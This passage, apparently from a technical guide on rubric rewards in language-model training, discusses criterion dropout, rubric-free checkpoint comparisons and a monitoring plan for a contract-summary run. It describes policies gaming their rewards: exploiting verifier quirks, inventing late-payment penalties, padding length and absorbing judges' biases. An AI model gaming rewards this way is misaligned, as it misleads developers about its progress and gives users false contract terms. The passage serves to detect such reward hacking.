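| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. Stopping the ordinary runs at their peaks would have given better models than continuing with dropout, though a developer needs a reliable signal of when to stop. Dropping about 60% of the medical criteria gave a lower average (27.7) than dropping none. Dropping similarly worded criteria together gave scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria independently, in both fields and at all three model sizes.

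Dropout can't fill a gap in the rubric. If each criterion has a chance $f$ of removal, an answer's expected lead over the rest of its group is its lead under the full rubric multiplied by $(1-f)$, which is the same factor for every answer. Removing criteria also can't penalize a fault that the full rubric doesn't penalize. The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it would leave the contract rubric unchanged.

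### Comparing checkpoints without the rubric

The comparison that exposed omissions in finished runs also works during training. The developer saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals. A judge then compares each checkpoint's answers with those of an earlier version, once with the rubric and once without it.

The firm could do this with 200 contracts that it keeps out of training. If two checkpoints are equally good, the newer one should win about half of the comparisons, with a standard error of

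$$\sqrt{0.25/200}\approx 3.5\text{ percentage points}$$

A win rate below 43% is therefore a reasonable warning. Over ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%, so the firm should confirm a warning on a second batch of contracts before changing anything.

A policy that has got worse during training may still beat the starting model, so the firm should also compare each checkpoint with the best earlier one.

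With this method, the judge's biases can decide the result, as the split verdicts on the science answers showed. Using judges from different companies at least exposes such disagreements. Asking judges for specific reasons helps more. If a judge says a penalty was invented, a person can check whether it is in the contract, but a complaint that a summary feels too long is harder to settle.

The judges also need the contract. Without it, they may mistake an invented penalty for a useful detail and prefer the worse summary.

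### When new criteria become new targets

A criterion added during training becomes part of the reward, so the policy can learn to exploit it like any other. A comparison can easily produce a bad criterion. In the limewater example, a criterion that rewards calling the reaction specific to carbon dioxide would teach the policy a false claim, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Similarly, a model that compares two contract summaries without reading the contract might add "states the late-payment penalty" to the rubric, which would replace an omission with a wrong criterion.

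New criteria can also repeat the old rubric's bias towards longer answers. Rezaei and colleagues list the criteria that OnlineRubrics added for a question about making a chemical from glyoxal. Five of them, worth 13 points in total, reward additional material: reaction monitoring, purification, an alternative route, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up. Another, worth 3 points, rewards a concise answer.

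Ding and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit quirks of a learned grader, and that shared biases may grow when the policy and the rubric writer come from the same base model. If that model is biased toward confident answers, for example, the policy will tend to write them and the rubric writer will tend to write rubrics that reward them.

A changing rubric also makes the training reward a poor measure of progress, because a score of 0.8 at step 300 may be based on different criteria than the same score at step 100. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean better benchmark results. The developer therefore needs an evaluation that stays the same when the rubric changes.

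A new criterion therefore needs the same checks as a repair made before training, using good and bad answers from several checkpoints. At least one judge should have no part in writing criteria, because once a judge's objections become part of the reward, training pushes the policy to satisfy them, and that judge's approval becomes weaker evidence that the answers have improved.

### Checks for one training run

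Suppose the firm trains on the three-criterion contract rubric and four things go wrong. The verifier credits summaries with a notice period that they never state. Some summaries invent a late-payment penalty. Others open with three paragraphs on a trivial clause. And every summary leaves out the termination fee, as the untrained policy's summaries did. The firm could run four checks, starting with the cheapest:

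1. At every step, record the average length of the summaries.
2. Every 25 steps, have a stronger verifier regrade a sample with the same rubric. The self-internalization gap is a cheaper substitute.
3. Every 50 steps, have two judges who can read the contracts, but not the rubric, compare the latest summaries with those of the starting model and the best checkpoint so far.
4. Halfway through, and after any confirmed warning, have a contracts specialist read 20 contracts with their summaries and list the faults before seeing the rubric.

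| Check | False credit for notice period | Invented penalty | Trivial clause first | Termination fee always missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | no | no | yes | no |
| Stronger verifier, same rubric | yes | no | no | no |
| Comparison without the rubric | if earlier summaries stated it | yes | yes | no |
| Specialist | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These entries assume that each judge and reader is competent and that the fault is common enough to appear in the sample.

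By step 100 of the run, the average summary might have grown from 60 to 120 words. That could be harmless, since a complete summary is longer than an incomplete one. The stronger verifier might reject many of the new credits for the notice period, in which case the firm would replace the training verifier before changing the rubric.

At step 150, the reward is still rising, but the latest summaries win only 38% of comparisons with those from step 100. A second batch gives a similar result. Both judges flag late-payment penalties in the latest summaries, and a person confirms that the contracts contain none. The firm returns to the checkpoint from step 100 and adds "states a term not in the contract" to the rubric with a weight of −5. It also adds a criterion that the fee, dates and notice period come first. It then attacks the new rubric and resumes training, using a new judge for later comparisons.

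The termination fee is still missing. The reward doesn't cover it, and the comparisons can't reveal the omission because no version of the policy has included the fee. The specialist finds the omission by reading the contracts.
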